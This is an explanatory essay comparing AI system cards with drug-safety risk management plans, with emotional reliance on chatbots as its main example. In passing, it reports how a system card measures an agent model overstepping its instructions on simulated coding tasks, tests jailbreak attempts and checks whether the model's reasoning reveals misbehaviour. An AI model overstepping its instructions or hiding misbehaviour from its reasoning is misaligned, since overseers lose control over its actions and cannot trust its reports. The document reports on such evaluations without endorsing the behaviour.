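# How AI developers disclose harms they anticipate but have not measured

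## System cards, drug safety monitoring and harms not yet measured

A system card is a document an AI developer publishes with a model or product, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other large developers publish one when they release a new model. Most of a card covers tests the developer has already run. Some cards also list harms the developer expects but has no data on yet, such as users becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

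Drug companies also face harms they suspect but have not measured, because a drug can have side effects that trials were too small or too short to reveal. Regulators have detailed rules on how companies must describe and follow up these suspected side effects, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to handle suspected harms. How far the drug rules could apply to AI depends on how similar the two cases are.

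### Model cards and system cards

The system card grew out of a shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a one- or two-page record of what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, and how well it performs for different groups of people, for instance by age, sex or skin type. The proposal was a response to a series of failures that people discovered only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women.

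Part of the reasoning came from medicine. Mitchell and colleagues point out that drug trials with only male participants had led to overdosing in women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

A model card describes one model, but a product usually contains more than that. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype system card for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed, covering several models and how they work together. Meta argued that the same image classifier might flag harmful pictures in one product and help recommend posts in another, so readers learn little about its effects on people from a description of the classifier alone. This also applies to chatbots, because features that belong to the product as much as to the underlying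 model can encourage attachment, including the chatbot's voice, its memory of past conversations and its check-ins with the user.

Developers have not settled on a single format. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, Meta has 22 system cards for systems behind Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose, and Google uses model cards with separate safety documents. The contents also vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

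In the United States, developers do not normally need a regulator's approval for a model or its card before release. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary review, under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order explicitly rules out reading it as a mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme, as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review may be less voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the resulting framework as licensing in all but name. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The California, New York and Illinois laws compared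 in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) instead centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Readers therefore have to take much of a system card on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because the results depended on internal test set-ups, very large computing budgets or configurations that the company does not sell. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

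### What fills a current card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 99 figures and 36 tables. OpenAI published it on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, and has since corrected some health scores and added appendices on two smaller models and on "dots", its always-on personal agents.

Most of the card concerns dangerous capabilities and the model's conduct when it works as an agent. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. In one test that supports the rating, Astra searched a widely used web browser for unknown flaws without expert guidance, and after 29 hours had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. To estimate how often Astra oversteps its instructions,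 OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work and counted 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other long passages cover biological weapons, attempts to trick the model out of its refusals, and whether its written reasoning would reveal misbehaviour.

The launch card covers emotional reliance in two places. For users under 18, it is one of six areas that OpenAI tests, and the company trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users in general, OpenAI runs long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using artificial users designed to be difficult, and reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. The passage on these simulations takes up about 1,600 of the card's roughly 192,000 characters,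 less than 1%. Including the whole under-18 passage, which also covers topics such as gore and age-restricted goods, the total is still under 4%. Both tests grade the model's replies, and the card reports no measurements of users after a conversation ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's list of the seven most important safety points about the launch, does not mention emotional reliance.

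Character counts are a crude measure, and a model that can break into a current browser warrants detailed coverage. Timing probably also explains part of the imbalance. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the contents as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations", and most of what OpenAI published on Astra's first day was also based on testing before release. A document published on release day cannot include six months of users' experience with the model, so it can cover a slow harm only as an expectation, a finding about older models, or a test of a proxy.

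### Diffuse harms

A diffuse harm affects many people slightly, appears slowly and has several possible causes. A good example is emotional reliance, which here means attachment to or dependence on an AI system at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, but only one or two in a school of 1,000 pupils who all used the chatbot, too few for a teacher to see a pattern. The harm is also hard to detect because it can be gradual. A stolen database has an owner, and the theft has a date and usually a log, whereas a friendship may lapse over a year because someone prefers talking to a chatbot, with no particular day on which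 the damage happened.

Counting lonely users also doesn't show whether the chatbot caused their loneliness. A man who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night may have drifted away from his friends because of it. He may equally have turned to it because his marriage ended, or both may be true, with his isolation and his chatbot use making each other worse. Separating these possibilities requires comparing him and users like him with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all.

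Attachment is also not a harm in itself. The test described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* checks replies against policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The word "unhealthy" matters because some people enjoy a chatbot's company and lose nothing by it. The 0.15% estimate counts people who show signs of attachment, but doesn't measure how many of them are worse off.

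An anticipated harm is one that the developer names as possible before it has data on how often or how badly it occurs. Emotional reliance was an anticipated harm in August 2024, when OpenAI named it as a risk of GPT-4o, a chatbot that speaks aloud (AllSides, *This is our last day together*, 2024). A measured harm is one with data, ideally on both frequency and severity. An unforeseen harm is one that nobody named until people had suffered it. The face recognition errors that Buolamwini encountered appear to be an example, at least on the public record. Emotional reliance is still only partly measured, because the published estimate covers how often a warning sign occurs but not how severe the harm is.

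A developer cannot disclose a harm it has not thought of. But once it has named a harm, one can fairly ask it to check for that harm among its users, because it knows what to look for.

### Drug safety after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mostly after they go on sale. It exists because trials before approval are much better at showing whether a drug works than at finding rare or late side effects.

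Trials typically test a new drug on a few thousand people, many of them for only weeks or months. For long-term medicines for non-life-threatening conditions, the international guideline ICH E1 recommends testing the drug on about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a year. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, the very frail and people on several other medicines. After approval, millions of people may take the drug for years, including people the trials left out.

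Some simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. Call the true rate p. The chance that any one person escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 people, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If two million people later take the drug, the clean trial result is compatible with as many as 2,000 cases of liver failure. Rarer harms will usually not appear in the trial at all. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no case among 3,000 people is about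 74%.

The rule works for any count of zero, including those in a system card. In the appendix on dots, OpenAI reports no misaligned behaviour across 151 tasks that included hints meant to mislead the agents. Three divided by 151 is about 2%, so the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of 1 in 50 on tasks of that kind. OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's zero failures on another test in the card do not establish how the model would behave in real settings.

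Diffuse harms are harder to detect than the rule of three suggests, because the rule assumes that somebody would recognise a case on seeing one. A heart attack in a 70-year-old, unlike liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old, does not stand out. If 1% of a drug's patients would have a heart attack in a given year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.1%, a trial would need roughly 160,000 people in each of two groups to show the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect). Emotional reliance looks more like the heart attacks, since many people are lonely or neglect their friends for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

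Because trials cannot settle such questions, monitoring continues after a drug is approved. Doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected harms. The company that sells the drug must collect the reports it receives and pass the serious ones to the regulator within a fixed time. The regulator (the FDA in the United States, the European Medicines Agency in the European Union) looks for patterns across all the reports. Its findings can lead to a new warning on the label, an order for a further study or, in bad cases, the end of sales. The reports are weak evidence. A patient may have fallen ill for some other reason, and many doctors never report, so the totals cannot show how often the drug causes harm.

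The main legal difference between the two fields arises before the first sale. A company may not market a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. The regulator examines the trial data, weighs the benefits against the known risks, agrees with the company on the label's contents, and can attach conditions that the company must meet to keep its product on the market. OpenAI made the corresponding decision about GPT-6 Astra internally. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. The card summarizes that report, omitting details that the company considers unsuitable for publication.

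## Known risks, suspected risks and missing information

A company applying to sell a new medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan that sorts safety concerns into harms the medicine is known to cause, harms it may cause, and gaps in knowledge. OpenAI's passage on emotional reliance in its GPT-4o system card of August 2024 mixes all three kinds of claim without labelling them, so readers have to work out which ones had evidence.

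### The categories and their definitions

The scheme comes from ICH's *Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2004), a guideline also known as E2E. ICH brings together regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States to agree on common technical rules. The guideline describes two linked documents, which a company starts preparing before its drug is approved. The safety specification summarizes the important identified risks, important potential risks and important missing information. The pharmacovigilance plan sets out what the company will do about them. The FDA issued the same text as its own guidance.

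The EU's version is in Module V of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued the module's second revision in March 2017, and EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* includes a third. The 2017 definitions run roughly as follows:

- An identified risk is an undesirable clinical outcome for which there is sufficient scientific evidence that the medicine causes it.
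- A potential risk is an undesirable clinical outcome that scientific evidence gives reason to suspect, but not enough to conclude that the medicine is the cause.
- Missing information is a gap in knowledge about safety in some expected use, such as long-term use, or in some group of patients. Nobody yet knows enough to tell whether the medicine's safety differs there from what studies have shown elsewhere.

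The words "clinical outcome" were meant to make the text stricter. In 2017, von Bruchhausen and Schirp, two drug safety writers at the company Boehringer Ingelheim, explained that companies had asked whether they could list "off-label use in children" (use that the regulator has not approved) as a potential risk. Under the revised text, companies must name the medical harm that such use might cause. By the same standard, "users form relationships with the chatbot" would not count as a risk because it describes a way of using the product, while "users lose touch with their friends" would at least name an outcome.

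According to EMA, a company that left pregnant women out of its trials has to list them as missing information only if there is a scientific reason to think the medicine's safety might be different for them. If there is a scientific reason to expect a particular harm, such as liver damage after years of use, the entry belongs under potential risks instead.

Entries can move between categories. Monitoring may turn up a safety signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between the medicine and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) tells companies to set out their evidence for concluding that the signal was false, that it points to a potential risk, or that it points to an identified risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, the signal stays open. A potential risk becomes an identified risk if further research confirms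 it, and is removed from the plan if research rules it out.

### What makes a risk important

The plan includes only important risks. An identified risk is important if it is likely to affect the balance between the medicine's benefits and its risks. Mild headaches, even if common, would rarely do so. A potential risk is important if it would affect that balance were further research to confirm it. If there is some evidence of a serious harm, a company therefore cannot leave it out just because that evidence is still weak.

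EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), a glossary for all the EU modules, also counts harms with implications for public health as important. It normally treats as important any harm likely to appear in the product information's warnings or contraindications.

The work a company must do depends on the category it lists a concern under. For an important identified risk, ICH asks for evidence that the medicine causes the harm, and for what the company knows about how severe, frequent and reversible the harm is and who is most at risk. The EU module usually calls for further study, measures to reduce the risk, or both. For an important potential risk, the company must present the evidence that led it to suspect the harm, and ICH anticipates further research into the suspected link. For missing information, the company must discuss how the gap affects predictions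 of the medicine's safety in ordinary use, and consider how to fill it.

ICH also gives the follow-up a fixed structure. For each important issue, the company states its objective, the proposed action and the reason for it, how it will monitor progress, and milestones for evaluating and reporting results. The company can tie a milestone to when study results are due, or to when enough people will have used the medicine for the harm to show up. A product with no special concerns needs only routine monitoring.

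Outsiders used to have trouble seeing these plans in full. Sharma (2022) reported in *EMA To Up Transparency On Drug Safety By Publishing Risk Management Plans* that EMA would begin publishing the complete plans.

### A worked example: Spravato

Spravato is a nasal spray for adults with depression that other treatments have not relieved. Its active substance, esketamine, is a form of ketamine, an anaesthetic that some people take recreationally. Janssen-Cilag's *Summary of Activities in the Risk Management Plan (RMP) for SPRAVATO (esketamine)* (2024) lists four important identified risks: drug abuse, temporary dissociation and distorted perception, disturbances in consciousness such as sedation, and raised blood pressure. The entry under both potential risks and missing information is "None".

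Janssen-Cilag lists drug abuse as an identified risk of the spray, although researchers observed no drug-seeking behaviour in the clinical trials and confirmed no case of anyone diverting the drug to other uses. Rather than wait for patients to become addicted, the company relied on a separate trial designed to test the potential for abuse, which suggested that the spray's potential was similar to ketamine's.

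Because of the listed risk of misuse and addiction, EMA allows Spravato only on special prescription and under the direct supervision of a healthcare professional. Janssen-Cilag limits pack sizes, runs a controlled access programme, and provides guides for patients and professionals. It is also surveying both groups on whether they understand how to reduce the risks. The survey is the only additional follow-up study in the summary, and it does not measure how many patients misuse the drug.

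The categories that are now empty once had entries. The *SPRAVATO (esketamine nasal spray) Risk Management Plan* (2024), the full document behind the summary, lists two potential risks of long-term use that were removed: memory impairment and interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition. Doctors had seen both in long-term ketamine users. Johnson & Johnson, which owns Janssen-Cilag, reports that no case of interstitial cystitis occurred in a trial with 802 patients. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 270 over the length of the trial. An entry of "None" therefore means that no remaining suspicion is strong or serious enough to list, and does not prove that the harm never occurs.

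### The GPT-4o passage, sentence by sentence

GPT-4o was the first OpenAI model to take in and produce speech directly, without converting it to text in between. Section 5.1 of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", has 15 sentences. OpenAI presents it as one of several case studies of potential societal impact. Sorted by the drug definitions, the sentences come out like this:

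| Sentences | Claim | Basis in the passage | Nearest drug category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | People attribute human traits to AI, and speech may strengthen this | A feature of the product | Potential risk, with no harm named |
| 3–4 | Models' false statements may lead to misplaced trust, and a human-like voice may make this worse | Published research | Identified risk for the false statements, potential risk for the rest |
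| 5–6 | Testers used language such as "This is our last day together" | Observation during testing | Safety signal at most |
| 7–8 | The effects over longer periods and in more varied groups need study | A stated gap | Missing information |
| 9–10 | Users may need less human contact | None | Potential risk, but without the evidence a listing needs |
| 11–12 | Long use may change social norms, for instance about interrupting | A feature of the product | Potential risk |
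| 13–14 | Memory and the ability to complete tasks may encourage dependence | Features of the product and one cited work | Potential risk |
| 15 | OpenAI intends to study emotional reliance further | None needed | Follow-up action |

The testers' language is the only thing in the passage that OpenAI observed in people. More than 100 outside people tested versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, and OpenAI's staff also tried it. In the last phase, 65 of the outside testers used the voice mode in the phone app, much as a customer would. OpenAI does not report how many people used such language, or in how many conversations. The one quotation, "This is our last day together", is also ambiguous, because a tester whose access was about to end could have said it fondly, jokingly or as a plain statement of fact.

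OpenAI calls these instances apparently benign, so they do not meet the EU definition of a risk, which requires an undesirable outcome. They fit the definition of a signal better because, in EMA's glossary, a signal can concern an event that is "either adverse or beneficial", as long as the possible link deserves checking. OpenAI similarly wrote that the instances pointed to a need for continued investigation.

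Sentences 7 and 8 come closest to a drug category as written. The EU module gives long-term use as its example of missing information. OpenAI suspected attachment in its testers, which gave it a reason to think that effects might change over time. Its call for "more diverse user populations" corresponds to the part of a safety specification where a company discusses groups it has not studied.

The claim about human contact has much weaker support. OpenAI suggests that users might form social relationships with the AI and then need other people less, which could benefit lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. A footnote adds that people might do this from preference or because they have no alternative. The distinction matters because replacing a weekly dinner with friends is different from filling an empty evening. But OpenAI cites no study for this claim, and an effect on a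 relationship is not necessarily a harm. A drug company would have to name the bad outcome and explain why it suspected its product.

OpenAI bases its concern about social norms on a known property of GPT-4o, which lets users interrupt it at any time. This would be rude in most human conversations, but OpenAI is guessing when it suggests that people may then interrupt each other more. It also infers that some people may come to depend on the model because a model that remembers details and completes tasks is convenient to use. EMA allows drug companies to reason this way too, and accepts a harm that "could be expected to occur based on the properties" of the medicine as a potential risk. However, the GPT-4o card does not label its inferences to distinguish them from its observation about testers, and it qualifies almost all the claims with "may", "might" or "potential".

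OpenAI did separate these things elsewhere in the same card. It lists six "observed safety challenges" of the voice feature, describes the risk and countermeasures for each, and gives test results for five. One challenge is that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which OpenAI says happened rarely during testing. The company says it restricted the model to preset voices and built a detector for any other voice, and that the detector caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests.

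Emotional reliance would not have fitted this format well in August 2024, because OpenAI had no results to report and no detector can stop a friendship from slowly weakening. The drug format could have included it. Emotional reliance would not have been listed as an identified risk, but withdrawal from other people could have been listed as a potential risk, with the testers' language as thin grounds for suspicion. Missing information would have covered use beyond the few months of testing and use by people unlike the testers. Each entry would also have needed an action and a milestone, whereas the passage has one sentence saying that OpenAI intends to study the subject further.

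### An earlier case: overreliance on GPT-4

OpenAI had already described a related harm, overreliance, in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4. It defined overreliance as users trusting and depending on the model too much, so that they miss its mistakes or fail to supervise it properly. OpenAI also warned that people might lose important skills or never develop them, and that overreliance would probably grow as models became more capable and their mistakes harder to spot.

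Overreliance is mainly misplaced trust in what a chatbot says, while emotional reliance is attachment to the chatbot. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases a chatbot invented has relied on it too much but may feel no attachment to it. The GPT-4o passage discusses misplaced trust, then attachment, and then returns to "over-reliance and dependence".

The GPT-4 section also combined claims with very different levels of support. The model's factual errors were well established, and OpenAI had measured them. OpenAI reasonably suspected that users would stop checking the model's answers. It also predicted, on the day it released the model, that users would lose skills over years of use. Under the drug scheme, only the factual errors would have counted as an identified risk.

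### Three hard cases

Chatbot behaviours that testers have seen but nobody has shown to be harmful, such as affectionate language, do not fit easily into these categories. Janssen-Cilag lists increased blood pressure as an identified risk of Spravato, even though the increases in its trials were temporary and generally went away without treatment. It can do so because doctors already know that high blood pressure can cause strokes and heart attacks, especially in people with damaged blood vessels. Blood pressure is a surrogate measure, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Affectionate language is so far only an observation worth following up. It could become a surrogate measure only if studies showed that people who use it go on to become more isolated or distressed than similar people who don't.

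Researchers may know that companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, cause a harm without knowing whether the model in question does. Suppose a good study found that one such app made heavy users lonelier, and nobody had run the same study on GPT-4o. EMA treats an event associated with other substances in the same class as a potential risk, even when no patient has suffered it from the new product. Under that rule, OpenAI would list loneliness as a potential risk of GPT-4o and then investigate. Such suspicions can later be confirmed or dropped. For Spravato (esketamine), the company lists abuse, a known risk of ketamine, as an identified risk, but has removed bladder damage, another known risk of ketamine, from the plan.

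Nobody has defined classes of AI products. Medicines in a class usually share a chemical structure or a way of acting on the body. GPT-4o and a companion app may be technically almost the same but differ in personality, marketing and users, and a developer that wanted a short list of risks could say that its general-purpose assistant is not a companion. It would be better to group products by their features. If an app's memory and human-like voice seem to drive attachment, then attachment is a suspected risk of any chatbot with both features, even if its developer doesn't call it a companion.

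Changed social norms are the hardest case, because no individual could report them. A valid case report in EMA's system needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspected medicine. If people become slightly quicker to interrupt one another after years of talking to deferential chatbots, there is no identifiable patient, and the person interrupted may never have used a chatbot. Antibiotic resistance is a partial parallel because it also harms people who never took the drug. But a laboratory can find resistant bacteria in a single patient, while no test can show whether chatbot use led to a particular rude remark.

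The EU definition of risk covers public health and even the environment, so a harm can count without a case report. But the 2017 module deals with clinical outcomes, which would not include a decline in people's manners. The module also allows a company to remove a potential risk when there is no reasonable prospect that further monitoring or study could clarify it. This is sensible for a medicine, because unanswerable questions distract from those the company can answer. Applied to chatbots, the same rule could remove the most diffuse harms from the list, because diffuse harms are hard to study. An AI version of the scheme would need to keep such harms on the list, perhaps as missing information with a note that no study under way can settle them.

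### One product and one cause

All three categories depend on a product that stays the same and a claim that it causes a particular outcome. ChatGPT fits them poorly because OpenAI can change its model, voice, memory and instructions while a study is still running, and because loneliness has many causes besides chatbots. On this view, calling emotional reliance a "potential risk of GPT-4o" makes a vague worry look like a precise hypothesis.

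Drug plans are more flexible than this objection suggests. EMA recommends that, where appropriate, one plan cover all of a company's products with the same active substance. The ICH guideline covers risks common to a class of drugs and harms that arise only when a patient takes two drugs together. It also suggests a new plan after a significant change to an existing product, such as a new dosage form or use in a new population. Adding a human-sounding voice to a text chatbot is about as significant a change.

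Drug safety also has ways of dealing with harms that have several causes. ICH advises companies to look up the background rate of a suspected harm, which is how often it occurs in patients with the same illness who do not take the drug. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the share of people of the same age and circumstances who become lonelier in a year without using one. In its Spravato summary, Janssen-Cilag names depression, stress, alcohol and family history among the risk factors for drug abuse, but still lists abuse as an identified risk of the spray.

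The best reply to the objection is that the labels describe the evidence for a claim, and the claim can be as narrow as the evidence requires. "GPT-4o causes emotional reliance" is too broad to investigate, but a study could support or refute the claim that adults who live alone and use the voice mode daily for six months see their friends less than similar adults who use text. Calling that narrower claim a potential risk means that no study has yet done so.

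A remaining difficulty is that AI products change. The esketamine in Spravato is the same molecule every year, so older evidence about it still applies, but a finding about GPT-4o may not hold for a successor with a different manner and a longer memory. Under the rule for drug classes, a harm that researchers had firmly established in one model would start again as a potential risk in the next, and it might never be classed as more than that if developers replace their models faster than anyone can finish a long-term study.

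## What system cards leave out

Labels such as "potential risk" only help with harms that a developer has written down. When a card does not mention a harm, the developer may never have thought of it, considered it and judged it minor, or known about it and decided not to disclose it.

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each release an always-on assistant, and none of their system cards mentions emotional reliance. Nobody at Alder raised the subject. Birch asked 200 trial users about their friendships, found no change after two months, and left the result out to save space. Cedar ran the same survey, found that heavy users were seeing their friends less, and cut the result from its card before launch. Although the cards are identical on this point, Alder needs to run a study, Birch has a reassuring result that other developers could use, and Cedar has misled its customers.

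A developer can remove some of the doubt about what a system card omits by marking the omissions. OpenAI does this for its safeguards by stating that details useful to attackers appear only in an internal report. Readers then know that something is missing and roughly why. A company could add a similar note, about a line long, for each harm it considered and set aside.

### What developers report on release day

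*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Each source was scored from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A source got 0 if it contained no evaluation and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

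The table groups the quarterly averages for release-day reports by year, weighting each quarter by its number of models.

| Impact | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
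| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Even for sensitive content, the best-covered impact overall, the average report offers roughly a vague mention. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) included anything about the people who label data and moderate content.

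Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive releases by the same developer, so new companies that never reported much could explain only part of the decline. Meta gave detailed bias evaluations for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the sample. Reporting by Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern. But for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias was back up to 1.09, while the average for environmental costs stayed at 0.18.

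Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, against 0.77 for developers' own reporting. (The release-day reports in the table average about 0.56.) Some of this gap comes from how the researchers found the outside work. They searched for papers that evaluated models on a particular impact, so nearly every paper they found had an evaluation to score, but they included developers' reports whether or not they had one.

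Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps in a system card. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by sending it prompts, but only the developer knows how many moderators it hired or how much electricity it used. Outside researchers can partly study emotional reliance by surveying users, but the developer holds the full record of how one person's conversations change over a year.

In a sample of developers, Google averaged 1.30 across all seven impacts, Meta 1.18, China's DeepSeek 0.77, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and China's Z.ai 0.29. This ranking depends heavily on which impacts one counts. Meta scored 2.75 on environmental costs and Anthropic zero, and without that category Meta's lead over Anthropic would be half as large.

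None of these scores covers emotional reliance. Reuel and colleagues used a scheme that separates properties of the model from effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, and they scored only the model's properties. They reasoned that effects on people depend on how someone deploys the model, which its original developer often knows little about. This reasoning is fair for a company that publishes a model for others to build on, but it applies less well to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT itself.

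The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators, would probably not reveal the gap either. According to Reuel and colleagues, the 2024 edition covered 14 models and assessed risk evaluations only in aggregate, with indicators such as "unintentional harm evaluation". A developer could presumably satisfy that indicator by testing for bias, without evaluating reliance.

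### The reasons developers give

In September 2025 the same researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Each of the explanations for a missing harm resembles something an interviewee said.

One interviewee said moderators' working conditions are highly important but typically overlooked. Another said that developers consider bias "to a reasonable extent" but do not treat it as a priority, and that they downplay it in the current political climate. A third said of environmental impacts that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything."

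When a system card omits emissions, the company might have measured them and hidden the figure, or it might have avoided measuring them so that it had nothing to hide. A company can also avoid measuring emotional reliance. If it never asks its users about their friendships, it has no bad result to suppress.

Interviewees also gave a more innocent reason for the omissions, which is that nobody knows how to measure the harms. One complained that most categories lacked meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones took an enormous amount of time. This probably explains much of the silence on privacy, but not the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown they could do that reporting.

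Commercial pressure affects which tests get done. According to one interviewee, evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Tests for sensitive content meet this standard because business customers worry about embarrassment, such as a screenshot of a chatbot producing a slur. A screenshot can't show that a user has gradually stopped phoning his sister, so companies have less commercial reason to test for that kind of harm. Users who become attached to a chatbot may also use it more often, so a study of reliance could find harm in the usage the company is trying to increase.

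Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common any of these motives are, and Reuel and colleagues caution that the sample underrepresents smaller organizations and much of the world. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because academic developers averaged only 0.77 on their release-day reports, above industry's 0.56 but below the score for a vague mention.

### Risk sections with nothing in them

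One remedy would be to give every card a heading for risks. Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models, has tried something similar by including a place for details of a model's risks in its default model card template.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 64,116. About 85% of those sections contained no substantive information about risk. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template's request for risk details in place. Others referred readers to a different card. After removing exact copies, the researchers had 2,672 distinct risk sections.

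The number of cards grew about fourteenfold between an October 2022 snapshot and the July 2024 one, but the share with any risk section fell from 17% to 14%.

These figures show that including a heading in a model card does not ensure that developers fill in the section. Hugging Face has no standard requirements for what a card must contain, so a developer can leave the section blank and still publish. The figures are weak evidence about large developers, since anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face.

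Unlike a system card, a drug company's risk management plan in the European Union has to address potential risks and missing information, the category for gaps in knowledge, even if the entry is "None", as it is for Spravato. A regulator reads the plan before the drug goes on sale, and the company may have to defend that entry. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had to fill in the same form, Alder would have to say that it had no data, Birch could report its survey, and Cedar could hide its result only by writing something false.

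Rao and colleagues also tested whether developers were writing about the right risks. They used a language model to extract and classify the risks in the cards, then compared them with academic lists of risks and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety failures and bias, which accounted for more than half of the incidents. Academic researchers focused more on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents.

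This is weak evidence that a developer was right to leave out the broader social harms. The incident database relies on journalists, who report events, so it is a poor test for diffuse harms. If a hundred thousand people each became slightly lonelier, the total harm would be far larger than that of a typical reported event and might not appear in the database at all.

### Emotional reliance in recent cards

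OpenAI has named emotional reliance in its safety documents since 2024, but the evidence and the promises vary from one document to the next.

| Document | Emotional reliance named? | Evidence | Follow-up promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o card, August 2024 | Yes | Testers' language, without figures | Further study, no date |
| Addendum to the GPT-5 card, October 2025 | Yes | Scores for the model's replies | None specific; the new tests "may evolve over time" |
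| GPT-6 Astra card, September 3, 2026 | Yes | Scores for the model's replies | Better measurement for younger users, no date |
| Dots appendix to the Astra card, September 29, 2026 | No | None | None |

In the GPT-5 addendum, OpenAI explains that it built the tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's Astra card gives a similar warning about the tests for under-18s.

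The Astra card also includes a rule, for users of all ages, that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. Teenagers also get reminders to take a break after long sessions. Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas of the teenage tests, including emotional reliance. After reporting these results, OpenAI commits to improving how it measures and reports "model performance for younger users", but this would not require it to find out how the teenagers are doing.

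In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic divides its mental health evaluations into those on suicide and self-harm and those on disordered eating. No heading in the table of contents mentions emotional reliance. The mental health part takes up about four pages, compared with about 27 on model welfare. Three weeks later, in the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic described that model's mental health results as comparable to its predecessor's.

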